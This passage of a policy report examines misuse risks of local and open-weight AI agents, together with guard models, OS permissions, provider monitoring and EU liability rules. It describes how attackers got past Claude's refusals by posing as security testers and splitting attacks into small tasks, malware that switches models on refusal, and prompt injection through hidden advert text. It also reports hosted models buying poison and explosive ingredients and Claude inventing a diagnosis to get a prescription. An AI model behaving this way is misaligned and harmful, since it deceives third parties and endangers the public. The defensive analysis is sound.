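Hosted models did badly too. In separate case studies, Sun and colleagues asked several of them to buy combinations of products that could make poisons or explosives. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all placed and paid for orders without refusing. Claude invented a diagnosis to get a prescription from an online doctor without being told to. A provider that receives every request can therefore still fail to prevent serious harm.

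### Servers that strangers can use

People who want an unsupervised model can use one on someone else's computer. Suppose Ruth wants to use the model on her home computer while she travels, so she makes it reachable from the internet without a password. Anyone who finds it can use it, and Ruth pays for the electricity.

Ollama, a program for running local models, accepts requests only from its own computer by default, but many users change this setting. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports that a 293-day search by the security company SentinelOne and the internet-scanning company Censys found 175,108 exposed Ollama servers in 130 countries.

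Far fewer servers were available at any one time. The scans found 36% of the servers only once, and a core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the observations. Home internet addresses often change, so the total may also count some computers more than once. Even so, about 5,000 capable servers were online 87% of the time on average, often enough for a stranger to use them regularly.

Most of these servers offer small models. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, and 72% of the quantisation formats that SentinelLABS recorded used four bits. Models this small can write scam emails in bulk. They would be much less useful for the attacks in the worm experiment, which needed a larger model and a specialised runtime.

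About 48% of the servers advertised support for tool calls, which SentinelLABS considers the most serious risk. But in Ollama, the label means only that a model can write tool calls. The server sends each call back to the program that made the request, so a stranger's calls would normally run on the stranger's own machine. Ruth's files would be in danger if she had also exposed an agent runtime or a document search connected to the model.

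The researchers also found at least 201 servers whose standard instructions told the model to ignore its safety rules. That is about 0.1% of the total, but they could see the standard instructions on only some servers.

SentinelLABS measured how many servers strangers could use, but not whether anyone had used them. *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*, by the security company Intezer, lists exposed servers among the ways attackers obtain models, along with leaked access keys and modified open-weight models sold on underground forums. Intezer considers the underground models useful for scam messages and simple malware, but much less capable than the best commercial models.

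### Malware that calls hosted models

Some attackers use hosted models despite the risk of refusals and bans. Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, found a Windows program called VOLTA-AUTODOXER that steals passwords, payment details and other personal data. According to Help Net Security's *AI-powered infostealer picks out the most profitable parts of your stolen data* (2026), the program sends a profile of the victim to a hosted model, which ranks the victim's assets by how easily a criminal could turn them into money.

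The malware VOLTA first sends its requests to Claude Opus 4.6. If the answer contains a phrase such as "I can't", it tries Kimi K2 and then Gemini 2.5 Flash. According to ITPro, Talos researcher Ryan Fetterman said this suggests that VOLTA's operator expects refusals. Kimi K2 has open weights, but VOLTA reaches all three models through OpenRouter, so companies receive the requests and could block them or close the account. The Indian Express' *What is Volta-Autodoxer, new AI-enhanced malware profiling victims for hackers in seconds?* reports that it is unclear whether anyone has used VOLTA in an attack.

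Talos also found CLOSEDQUORUM, malware that asks four hosted models to vote on its next step. Ordinary malware often takes orders from a server that the attacker runs and defenders can block. CLOSEDQUORUM doesn't need such a server, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move*. The copy Talos examined contained placeholder access keys, so Talos never saw it attack a real target.

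Attackers used an earlier program, LAMEHUG, against real targets. Splunk's *From Prompt to Payload* describes how it arrived in emails disguised as official documents and used models hosted on Hugging Face to write commands for stealing data. Ukraine's computer emergency team identified it in July 2025.

| Program | Model it uses | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| LAMEHUG | models hosted on Hugging Face | real attacks |
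| VOLTA-AUTODOXER | three models through OpenRouter | unclear |
| CLOSEDQUORUM | four hosted models | sample with placeholder keys |
| PromptLock | open models | university prototype |
| Toronto worm | open-weight model, designed to run on captured machines | laboratory experiment |

The only program in the table with confirmed use in attacks calls models hosted by a provider. This is weak evidence that attackers prefer hosted models, because Talos finds such malware partly by searching files for the addresses of model providers. That search would miss a criminal who writes scam messages with a local model.

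Refusals seem to be a weak barrier for attackers. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a study of traces that attackers left behind, found that most of them could persuade models to comply without sophisticated techniques. Novices created harmful programs of limited ability, while experts built much more sophisticated ones.

### How to measure marginal risk

The marginal risk of releasing a model depends on what attackers would have used without it. In the phone tests, GUI-Owl completed 78% of the harmful tasks, which was 72 percentage points more than GPT-5.4 but 8 points less than Gemini 3.1 Pro and 18 points less than AutoGLM. Switching to GUI-Owl would therefore raise the completion rate for an attacker who only had GPT-5.4, but lower it for one who could already use either of the other two.

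The last two comparisons are more realistic because attackers can usually choose the best tool available to them. In those comparisons, GUI-Owl's release added little to what people could already do. But completion rates measure one task at a time, so they don't show what happens to an attacker who keeps going.

A local model can make it easier to repeat a harmful task many times, even if it is no more capable than a hosted one, because no provider can close the user's account. Suppose a provider had a 1% chance (an invented figure) of detecting each harmful task and closing the account. Someone sending 10,000 scam messages through the hosted model would lose about 100 accounts. A local model would hardly help someone who wanted to buy one dangerous substance, since the provider would miss that task 99% of the time.

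The marginal risk of small open-weight models is therefore probably highest for repetitive abuse such as scams, harassment and fake reviews. These tasks need little skill, and small models could already do them in the phone tests. For a rare, severe attack that depends on expert knowledge, a hosted model is often the stronger tool, and a careful attacker may need it only briefly. No study described here measured how often providers catch such users, so the size of the difference is unknown.

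### The case against releasing weights

Critics of open release stress that it is irreversible, that the models cost almost nothing to run and that nobody can ban a user.

Irreversibility is the strongest of these arguments. It matters more because, as the worm experiment suggests, a developer cannot find out everything a model can do before releasing it. In that experiment, an unmodified 2025 model became much more useful for attacks once researchers had built a better program around it. If this happened with a hosted model, its provider could add a check or withdraw the model.

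Harmful tasks cost less to run on a local model than on a hosted one, but the difference matters less than it seems to. At the speeds Sun and colleagues measured, a graphics card drawing 450 watts would use about 7 kilowatt-hours for 1,000 harmful phone tasks, or about $1.50 of electricity at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. The same number of tasks would cost $215 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and $37.50 with Seed 2.0 Pro.

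But the attacker also has to buy the card. At an assumed price of $2,000, it would pay for itself after about 9,400 tasks compared with Gemini, or 55,000 compared with Seed. One phone working without a break would take about six days to do 9,400 tasks and more than five weeks to do 55,000. Hosted models also cost little compared with what crime can earn. A fraud that brings in $100 would pay for about 465 attempts with Gemini. The saving matters more for a worm, which runs on stolen hardware and so needs neither money nor an account that could reveal its owner.

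Nobody can ban a user from a model that no provider supervises. But a scammer who runs one still needs a social media account, a phone number and a way to receive money, and the companies that supply these can cut the scammer off. Such bans protect less against harm that happens entirely on machines the attacker controls, such as planning an attack or writing malware. Relying on them also shifts the work of stopping abuse from the model's provider to companies that see only its results.

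### The case for releasing weights

Supporters of open release, including Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, say that it benefits privacy, defence and research, and that leaving control of powerful models to a few companies is dangerous.

Local models protect privacy because Ruth can use one without sending her health records to a provider. But a model doesn't need public weights to run locally, as Apple's iPhone model shows. Public weights also let Ruth choose the runtime and disconnect the whole system from the internet, so she doesn't have to trust the company's description of what it collects. For most users, though, privacy is a stronger argument for local processing than for open release.

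Defenders need unsupervised models for some of the same reasons as attackers. A hosted model may refuse to help a security team test its own network. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* suggests that companies consider a system that passes refused requests to an unrestricted local model. VOLTA does essentially the same thing with hosted models. Guan and colleagues propose adapting their worm to find and patch weaknesses before an attacker can use them.

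These proposals don't establish that defenders would gain more than attackers. Defenders also have to fix the weaknesses they find. A patch for the flaw that WannaCry exploited had been available for months before the attack, but many organisations hadn't installed it. A large company can use a local model to test its systems every night, but Ruth will probably never test her home computer. Open models may therefore help well-run organisations defend themselves while leaving households and small businesses more exposed.

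The research argument has better evidence. The worm experiment, the self-replication test and much of the phone study depended on open-weight models. Sun and colleagues also used public weights to study why agents carried out tasks they could recognise as harmful. They identified parts of GUI-Owl that were more active when it read harmful questions. These parts were much less active when the model carried out a harmful task than when it judged one. Strengthening their activity raised the refusal rate from 0% to 62.5%, while the success rate on ordinary tasks fell only from 61.2% to 59.7%.

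That kind of experiment requires access to a model's internal workings, which outsiders rarely have with hosted models. A developer could give vetted researchers this access without releasing the weights, much as Guan and colleagues plan to do with their worm. But the developer would then decide who could study its model, and might exclude its critics. The repair also can't stop someone who wants a harmful agent, because they can leave it out.

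The argument that open weights guard against concentrated power is the hardest to test. If only a few companies controlled all capable models, they could decide what everyone else may ask, charge what they liked, or cut off a customer or a country. A downloaded model protects against this because it keeps working whatever its developer later decides, but for the same reason a dangerous release cannot be undone.

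Open release spreads control over how models are used much more than control over who makes them. The three most common model families on the exposed servers that SentinelLABS counted were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, from Meta, Alibaba and Google. Few other organisations can afford to train competitive models from scratch. Public weights help powerful institutions as well as individuals, since governments and employers can run a model without any outside company seeing how they use it.

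A developer can offer a model as a hosted service for several months, watch how people misuse it and let outsiders build better runtimes for it before deciding whether to publish the weights. This would delay the benefits of release without giving them up. It would also have given OpenAI or Meta a chance to discover an attack like the Toronto team's while they could still respond, though not if the attack depended on a runtime invented two years later.

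## What can block or detect a harmful action

Every request to a hosted model passes through the provider's servers, so the provider can link requests to an account, scan them for abuse, log them, limit their rate, ban accounts, and update the model for everyone. When someone runs a downloaded model, its developer can do none of this. Any protection then has to come from software around the model, the operating system, or companies whose services the agent uses.

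### How Anthropic detected a spying campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) shows what a provider can do with its logs. In mid-September 2025, the company discovered that a group was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government. Anthropic believes the group, which it calls GTG-1002, works for the Chinese state. The company confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

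The attackers got past Claude's refusals by claiming to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. They also split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own, so a check of single requests could easily miss it. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained, and its investigators then used the logs to work out what had happened. At its peak, the group made thousands of requests, at several operations per second, which is faster than anyone could type. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work without human help.

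Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned the group's accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It later improved its classifiers for detecting cyberattacks. But it detected the campaign only after the attacks had begun, and it could see only what the group did with Claude.

Anthropic also studied 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, a subset of its bans in that period. It found them through automated safeguards and human investigations. This count can't show what share of attackers the company catches, because nobody knows how many it missed.

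An account can also identify the wrong person. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who broke into a company, stole access keys for AI services, and used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

| What a hosted provider can do | What remains with a local model |
|---|---|
| Link requests to an account | no account |
| Scan requests | a scanner, if the user runs one |
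| Keep logs | the user's own logs, if the user keeps them |
| Limit request rates | the speed of the hardware |
| Ban users | nothing |
| Update the model | a new version that the user can ignore |

A phone's hardware limits how fast an agent can act. PrismML measured 11 tokens per second for the 1-bit Bonsai, and at that speed a 30-token tool call takes almost three seconds. One phone therefore could not match GTG-1002's pace, although a rack of graphics processors could.

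In a tiered system, the cloud provider can still scan, log and refuse the requests it receives, unless its servers are sealed. But an attacker could keep the plan on a local model and send the cloud only harmless-looking pieces, much as GTG-1002's software did. This would hide the attacker's purpose from the provider as effectively as the same method hides Ruth's illness.

### Guard models that check an agent's actions

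A guard model on the device can replace some of the provider's scanning. Suppose Ruth asks her agent to send Daniel money using the phone number in his last WhatsApp message. The agent finds the number and opens a payment app. A few steps later, text hidden in an advert causes it to select someone else. A guard that checks only the current screen can't detect that the recipient is wrong.

*MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) describes a guard with 2 billion parameters built for this kind of problem. Before each action, the guard receives Ruth's request, the current screen, the proposed action and up to three earlier steps. It also keeps short notes, which it rewrites at every step. The notes record what Ruth has authorised, including details the agent looked up for her, any conflicting actions or outside instructions, and the tasks already completed. Daniel's number therefore stays in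 the notes after the WhatsApp message has dropped out of the guard's history.

An early version of the guard was much more accurate when its notes covered authorisation. It was tested on 35 pairs of matching actions, with only one action in each pair authorised by the user. With full notes, the guard blocked the unauthorised action and allowed the other in 22 pairs. Without the notes on authorisation, it did so in only 7.

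To train the guard, the researchers built or adapted 32 apps that record the real effect of each action, such as whether money moved. They tested the guard on 210 harmful runs, each paired with a harmless run in which the user had authorised the same operations.

| Guard | Violations blocked | Harmless runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, in the cloud | 95.5% | 7.6% |
| MobileGrail, most accurate version | 76.2% | 15.7% |
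| MobileGrail, 4-bit version timed on a phone | 71.4% | 14.3% |
| Same small model without the training | 64.5% | 75.7% |

Training made the small model much more useful, mainly by reducing false alarms. The cloud model was still better on both measures, but every screen it checked would have to leave the phone. Gemini wrote the examples that MobileGrail learned from, so the comparison may favour it. Ordinary use would probably cause fewer false alarms than the table suggests, because the harmless runs all involved consequential operations such as payments.

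The guard is slow and uses a lot of memory. On a phone with a Snapdragon 8 Elite chip, a check takes a median of 4.7 seconds. The screenshot agents in the comparison by Gu and colleagues averaged 18.6 steps per task, so checking every step would add almost a minute and a half. The guard also needs about 3.9 GB of memory, as much as the 1-bit Bonsai's weights. Together, they would exceed the roughly 6 GB that PrismML says is available to a model on a 12 GB iPhone. Checking only payments and messages would save time, but the guard would miss the earlier screens it needs for its notes.

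In a live test on 110 tasks, the most accurate version reduced fully successful attacks on a 27-billion-parameter agent from 13 to 3. Partly successful attacks rose from 12 to 18, because an attack that the guard interrupts before the harmful step counts as partial. The agent also completed 58 tasks instead of 48. When the guard blocks an action, it tells the agent what not to do, and the agent can go back to the user's request.

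### Guard models that check text

SAFESHIELD, by Zhou and colleagues, screens each request to a small chat model with fixed rules and a separate detection model, then runs further checks on the chat model's answer. In a test with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the system blocked 88.0% of 200 harmful prompts and refused 10.5% of 200 harmless ones. The Qwen model alone blocked 69.0% of the harmful prompts and refused 1.5% of the harmless ones. On a broader set of 600 difficult cases, SAFESHIELD made the right decision 83% of the time.

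The researchers also tested a version that recorded each refusal at the input check but let the request continue. It stopped 54.0% of harmful requests, down from 81.5%, although the input check was as accurate as before. Software like OpenClaw can have the same flaw if its runtime checks permission only after carrying out an action.

Rejecting a request early takes little computation, and in one logged example a fixed rule did so in under a millisecond. Checking an answer can take much more. To detect made-up claims, SAFESHIELD generates several versions of the answer and compares them, which could multiply a phone's battery use.

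LiteLMGuard, which Zhou and colleagues cite as a lightweight guard for limited hardware, also filters text prompts. A text filter helps if Ruth's nephew asks her home computer how to make a weapon, but it does little about the fake invoice, because "pay this bill" is harmless text and the danger is in the account number.

### Permissions on Android and iOS

An operating system can prevent some harm without judging whether an action is dangerous. Android and iOS run each app in a sandbox that keeps it away from other apps' data, and they require permission for access to things like the microphone or contacts. If Ruth's agent has no access to her photos, a malicious email can't make it send them to anyone.

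A phone agent is useful largely because it can cross these boundaries. *ActReal* (2026) notes that an agent working across apps has to read the screen, open apps, collect information from them and act in them. On Android, it can do much of this through the Accessibility Service, which Google created for people with disabilities. The service gives an app structured access to interface content and a way to interact with it (*Not an A11y*, 2026). One attack in that paper hides instructions in labels that are invisible on the screen but readable through the service.

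Google's *Use of the AccessibilityService API* restricts this route by prohibiting Play store apps from using the service to "autonomously initiate, plan, and execute actions or decisions". Apps may still follow fixed, human-written rules, such as turning on silent mode at 10 p.m. Verified tools for people with disabilities are exempt, but general assistants don't qualify. Google can suspend an app that breaks the policy or close its developer's account. The current wording took effect on January 28, 2026. Google's *Permissions and APIs that Access Sensitive Information* (2025) explains that autonomous use can change settings without permission, get around privacy controls and act without the user's knowledge.

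Google also limits what Play apps can read. An app may ask for text messages and call logs only if the user has made it the default app for messages, calls or assistance. Under a policy Google scheduled for October 28, 2026, apps that don't need the whole address book must use a picker that shares only the contacts the user selects. Ruth's agent could then get Daniel's number without receiving everyone else's.

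These are mostly store rules, so someone who installs an app from elsewhere can avoid them. A restriction in the operating system is harder to get around. According to Android Authority's *Android's Advanced Protection Mode now targets your favorite customization, automation apps* (2026), Google was testing one in February. With Advanced Protection Mode on, the phone would refuse accessibility access to apps that aren't disability tools and withdraw it from those that already have it.

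Apple has traditionally been stricter than Android. An ordinary iPhone app can't read or tap another app's screen, so an outside agent depends on the actions that other apps offer, such as adding a task to a list. This restriction prevents many of the mistakes in the Android tests, but it also lets Apple and app developers decide what Ruth's agent can do.

### Agents that go around the screen

These protections depend on whether an agent uses the screen or the command line. The Android Debug Bridge (ADB) lets a connected computer send typed commands to a phone. Gu and colleagues compared two agents deleting a video. The agent that used the screen needed seven steps, including a tap to confirm the deletion. The command-line agent used ADB to list the files, delete the video and check that it was gone, without encountering a confirmation button.

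ADB has broad permissions of its own, so an agent that uses it doesn't have to request each app permission separately. The tested agents had tools for reading files and searching app databases, and one test task was to list the apps with permission to use the phone's location. But these tests used an emulator. On an ordinary phone, Android normally blocks ADB from most apps' private databases unless the owner has removed the built-in restrictions.

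*Effects of parental controls in the context of Digital Forensics* (2026) explains that ADB works only if someone has turned on Developer Mode. Ruth's phone is therefore safe from this route by default. If she turns on Developer Mode so that her home computer can control the phone, anyone who hijacks the agent on that computer gets the same access.

A more secure design would give agents a route with its own permissions. *ActReal* describes Aura, which divides the work among a central agent, separate sandboxed agents for individual apps, and a control layer that enforces fine-grained permissions. A hijacked shopping agent would then have no direct access to the user's messages.

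Users of open runtimes can get some of this protection by running the agent under a separate computer account that can open only a few folders. They can also give it a payment card with a low limit. If Ruth's agent has a card with a $50 limit, a fake invoice can cost her at most $50.

### Confirmation before irreversible actions

The runtime can pause before an action and ask Ruth to approve it. To avoid dozens of requests a day, it should ask only about actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, deletions and messages.

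Holding a payment before it goes through is easy if the agent uses tool calls, because ordinary code can hold every call named `pay_invoice`. It's harder if the agent taps buttons on a screen, because a button labelled "Send" might transfer the money immediately or open another page that asks for confirmation. Zhang and colleagues thought this difference was too hard for a small guard model to learn for every app, so they tolerated early warnings at such buttons during training.

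If the model writes the confirmation message, a hijacked model could ask Ruth to approve "Daniel's invoice" and leave out the new account number. The runtime should instead copy the amount and account number directly from the tool call and state that Ruth has never paid this account before.

A delay can sometimes replace asking the user for approval. If the runtime holds outgoing emails for ten minutes and shows them in a list, Ruth can cancel a bad one without having to approve the rest. This doesn't work for urgent messages, or if she never looks at the list.

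### What local logs can reveal

A log can help Ruth find out what happened and prevent it from happening again, though it can't stop the action itself. SAFESHIELD records each decision with the rule behind it, the information the system consulted and the outcome. It records approvals as well as refusals, which matters because the most damaging action is often one that every check allowed.

A hijacked agent with full access to Ruth's files could easily tamper with a log kept on the same computer, for example by deleting the entries about its own actions. She can make this harder by sending copies of each entry to another device that accepts new entries but doesn't let the agent change or delete old ones.

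Logs can also expose attackers. According to Cisco Talos' *Why metaphor may dictate your security strategy*, the study that found most attackers could persuade models to drop their refusals relied on prompt logs left on computers. Such evidence probably overrepresents careless attackers, since careful ones delete their logs.

### App stores, model-hosting sites and networks

An app store can remove a malicious agent, and a model-hosting site such as Hugging Face can remove a model advertised for fraud. Removing a model makes it harder for casual users to find, but copies that people have already downloaded keep working.

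A network operator can usually see which servers a computer contacts, even when encryption hides the content. An accounting computer that starts contacting four AI providers at night would look suspicious. Malware that runs its own model wouldn't make those connections, although it might create other unusual traffic. In the Toronto worm experiment, infected machines without a powerful graphics processor had to send their reasoning requests to other infected machines. A company that monitored its internal network could notice these requests, but Ruth's internet provider probably couldn't, because traffic between devices in her home doesn't pass through it.

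### Banks, shops and message services

Many harmful actions reach a company that can block them without knowing which model was involved. If Ruth's agent tries to pay the fake invoice, her bank can see that she has never paid this account and that the name on it doesn't match. The bank can then hold the payment and call her. This works whether the agent misread the invoice, obeyed a hidden instruction or was never involved.

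A messaging service can limit how many strangers a new account contacts each day. With a hypothetical limit of 50, a scammer who wants to reach 10,000 people needs 200 accounts for one day, or one account for 200 days. The scammer's local model can write all 10,000 messages overnight, but the service still controls how quickly they are sent.

A shop could check the whole order and refuse a dangerous combination of products, even if each one is legal. In the case studies by Sun and colleagues, hosted models bought combinations that could make poisons or explosives. A buyer can avoid this check by dividing the order among several shops, because no single shop would then see the combination.

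Some services also try to detect automated use, but *ActReal* says this is harder when the agent is built into the phone's operating system. Blocking all automation would also block Ruth's honest agent. A bank could instead give agents their own login, with a low spending limit and no permission to add payees. This would be less convenient for Ruth, but the bank could tell her actions from her agent's.

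### Finding malware that contains prompts

Many malware programs that use a language model carry the instructions for the model in their own files. Cisco Talos built a free tool called CAIRN to search for such traces. According to Help Net Security, it works from information already extracted from suspicious files, so researchers don't have to download or run the malware. It looks for embedded prompts, the addresses of AI providers, code that coordinates models, and text meant to mislead AI-based malware scanners.

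CAIRN sorts its findings into three levels. The lowest means only that a file contains text related to AI, which is also true of many harmless programs. The middle level requires a combination of traces that suggests the program uses a model. The highest is for confirmed malware families.

The tool led Talos to CLOSEDQUORUM, the malware that chooses its next step by a vote among four hosted models. It also helped researchers trace a trick for misleading AI scanners from a security instructor to unrelated malware, where the trick appeared within 12 months of its first confirmed criminal use.

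Malware with a local model needs no provider's address, which would make it harder to find. It still needs prompts, but an attacker could encrypt them or download them later to hide them from a search. Malware that brings its own model would be easier to find by size, because it has to install a file that is usually hundreds of megabytes or more, whereas CLOSEDQUORUM takes up only 16.4 MB.

Attackers can also use AI to change their malware once security software recognises it. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents automatically modified and rebuilt its malware until security products stopped detecting it. Lists of known malicious files therefore become outdated faster. If a scammer uses a local model only to write messages, there is no malware for CAIRN to find.

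### Who can switch the safeguards off

A safeguard's value depends on who controls it. Suppose Ruth has a work phone that her employer manages and a home computer with Muse Glimmer and OpenClaw. A scammer owns a computer with the same software as Ruth's home computer.

| Safeguard | Ruth's managed phone | Ruth's home computer | Scammer's computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model | phone maker or employer controls it | Ruth can remove it | scammer removes it |
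| Permissions and sandbox | employer can prevent changes | Ruth sets the limits | scammer allows everything |
| Confirmation | agent's maker sets the rules | Ruth can turn it off | scammer turns it off |
| Local log | employer may hold a copy | Ruth can delete it | scammer keeps none |
| App-store rules | employer can block other sources | OpenClaw doesn't need an app store | no effect |
| Bank and message-service checks | the service controls them | the service controls them | the service controls them, but the scammer can change accounts |

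A safeguard that Ruth can remove is still useful to her, because she wants to avoid paying a fraudster and so has a reason to keep it running. The main risks on her home computer are that she never installs one or turns it off after too many false alarms.

Ruth's agent must not be able to switch the safeguards off either. An agent with full access to her files could follow a hidden instruction to edit the guard's settings or turn off confirmation, which could remove the protection against later prompt injections. She should therefore keep those settings under a separate account that the agent can't use.

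The managed phone is safer against both problems because Ruth and her agent have less power to change it. But she gives up some control and depends on her employer to choose sensible rules. The scammer can skip any safeguard on their own computer, so only outside services can impose limits.

### Whether device monitoring would become surveillance

Device makers could try to close this gap by building a monitor into every phone and computer to report serious misuse. The case for this is strongest when someone prepares harm entirely offline, because no bank or message service can detect it in time. People who use hosted models already accept that a company may scan their requests, and a monitor that runs on the device and reports only serious cases could reveal less about them. Potential victims would also benefit. Anthropic warned organisations targeted by GTG-1002, but nobody can give such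 a warning when the attacker uses a local model.

Opponents can reply that a monitor on a personal device has access to far more than requests to a chatbot. On Ruth's phone, it could read her notes about Daniel, her hospital appointments and everything on her screen. Once it can send reports, a government or company could expand what it looks for. The Schneier on Security essay *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* describes a possible future in which AI systems notice even littering and jaywalking and immediately alert the authorities. The essay is about surveillance in general, but a monitor on every phone would provide much of the information such a system needs.

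The disagreement depends largely on whether the monitor would catch its intended targets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 10 million devices and scammers own 1,000 of them. The monitor catches 90% of the scammers and wrongly reports 0.1% of honest owners. It would report 900 scammers and about 10,000 honest people, or 11 honest people for each scammer. If 800 of the scammers switched to computers without the monitor, it would catch only 180 scammers but still report about 10,000 honest people, or 56 for each scammer.

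Manufacturers could stop scammers from switching by making computers that run only approved software. This would make the monitor more effective, but it would also end the freedom to run and modify open models, which is why many people want them. Older computers without this restriction would also remain in use for years.

A guard that keeps its warnings on the device avoids most of these objections. MobileGrail gives its warnings to the agent, and it runs on the phone mainly to avoid sending every screen to a company. An employer with access to a managed phone could still misuse the guard's notes, so the guard should keep as little as possible and delete its notes when a task ends.

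Reporting is easier to justify on an employer's computers than on personal devices. A hospital, for example, owns its machines and can tell staff what it monitors, limit the monitoring to work systems and prevent staff from removing the monitor. On personal devices, compulsory reporting would expose many honest people, while determined criminals would avoid it, so checks by banks and message services are a better way to limit scams. Those checks also involve surveillance, but they cover only payments and messages sent through the service. They would miss an attacker who prepares everything offline, but so, probably, would a monitor that the attacker can remove.

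## Who is answerable when a local agent causes harm

In a tiered system, several people and companies contribute to each of an agent's actions, and some of them have never dealt with one another. If an action causes harm, the compensation a victim can recover depends largely on what each contributor controlled, what each should have foreseen and what the victim can prove.

### A wrong payment and a damaging message

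Suppose an American developer publishes a 4-billion-parameter model under the Apache 2.0 licence. A hobbyist retrains a copy so that it asks for approval less often, and shares it online for free. A company builds the hobbyist's version into a phone agent that costs €5 a month and sends hard steps to a hosted model. Ruth, who lives in the EU, installs the agent and lets it pay bills without asking her.

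A fraudster then emails her an altered invoice for repairs to her flat. As in the earlier invoice example, the phone's model overlooks the cloud model's condition that the account number match the previous one, and it pays the fraudster €4,000. The next day, the agent answers an email from Ruth and Daniel's manager and quotes a saved note in which Daniel calls the manager incompetent, and Daniel loses a promotion.

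The fraudster is the most to blame for the payment but is probably impossible to find. The table lists the others involved.

| Party | Controlled | Knew | Could prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | training and first tests | how its own version behaved | its test results |
| Hobbyist | the extra training | that the new version asks less often | the training files, if kept |
| App maker | choice of model, runtime, router, default settings, updates | that the app would make payments | its tests and app versions |
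| Phone maker | system permissions, app store | that people install agents | little about this payment |
| Cloud provider | the hosted model | the escalated request | the request and answer, if it keeps them |
| Ruth | the app's permissions and her own settings | what she asked for | the local log, emails and bank statement |

The app maker had the most control over both events. It chose the hobbyist's version, connected it to payments and could have added ordinary code to compare the account numbers. The hobbyist weakened the behaviour that might have prevented the payment, but did not know a company would let the model spend a stranger's money.

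### What the AI Act requires of the developer

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, since August 2, 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use training compute as a rough test. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations, and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and its developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. For many language models:

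training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The guidelines include two small models whose developers used 36 trillion training tokens. Training the model in Ruth's agent on that many tokens would have taken about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly nine times the first threshold but a twelfth of the second. A model with 30 billion parameters would have taken 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still below the second threshold. FunctionGemma, with 270 million parameters, would need about 62 trillion training tokens to reach the first.

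Training compute can understate what a small model can do. When a small model learns from a larger one, as Muse Glimmer did from Muse Spark, the compute used to train the larger model doesn't count towards the small model's total. The Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as posing a systemic risk if it is as capable as the most advanced models, but few models that fit on a phone are likely to qualify.

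Below that level, the Act requires little of open-source developers. The European Commission's *Article 53* page, which includes amendments up to July 27, 2026, lists four main duties:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give information to companies that build on the model
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content

Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two obligations, and those outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. The developer of Ruth's model must therefore produce a copyright policy and a training summary, neither of which would have made the payment less likely. To qualify for the exemption, it must also publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, including its limitations, so the app maker would at least have that information.

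A downloadable model can fail to qualify for the exemption because of its licence. Apache 2.0 fits the Commission's description of an open-source licence, but a licence that excludes larger businesses, such as the one for Liquid AI's LFM3, probably doesn't. The Commission allows proportionate restrictions on uses that seriously threaten public safety or fundamental rights, so a developer could ban weapons development without necessarily losing the exemption.

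Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a model recalled from the market, but that wouldn't remove copies from people's computers. Developers of models released before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. So far, the EU's AI Office has mainly held compliance talks with companies, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. The compute threshold may also change, since LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of it among the Commission's priorities.

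### When a modifier becomes a provider

*Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, notes that the EU AI Act doesn't say when someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the modification must use more than a third of the original training compute.

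If the hobbyist trained on 100 million tokens, the modification took about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The threshold is 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP, or 120,000 times as much, so the hobbyist would have to train the model on 12 trillion tokens to reach it.

This test measures the wrong thing for safety, because OpenAI needed only a short stage of extra training to cut its open model's refusals to nearly zero. The European Commission chose the test partly because it's easy to check, and its *General FAQ* explains that the high threshold lets most people adapt models without excessive paperwork. That is a fair aim, since even a modifier who crossed the threshold would mostly have to document the changes. But the threshold also means the Act barely covers people who remove safeguards from small models. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently.

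The app maker supplies an AI system, meaning a model plus the software that makes it usable, so different rules apply. The Act exempts open-source systems unless they are high-risk or fall under its prohibitions or transparency rules, according to Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*. Ruth's app isn't open-source, so the exemption doesn't cover it, but a bill-paying assistant isn't normally high-risk. The app maker may have to ensure that people who deal with the agent know it's an AI.

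That could change if Ruth's employer used the same agent to rank job applicants. Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a business that gives an AI system a new, high-risk purpose becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. These duties won't apply until late 2027 or 2028, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

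The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) gives injured people a right to compensation without requiring them to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The AI Act doesn't give Ruth such a right. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. Member states must write it into national law by the same date. Earlier products stay under a 1985 directive that doesn't mention software.

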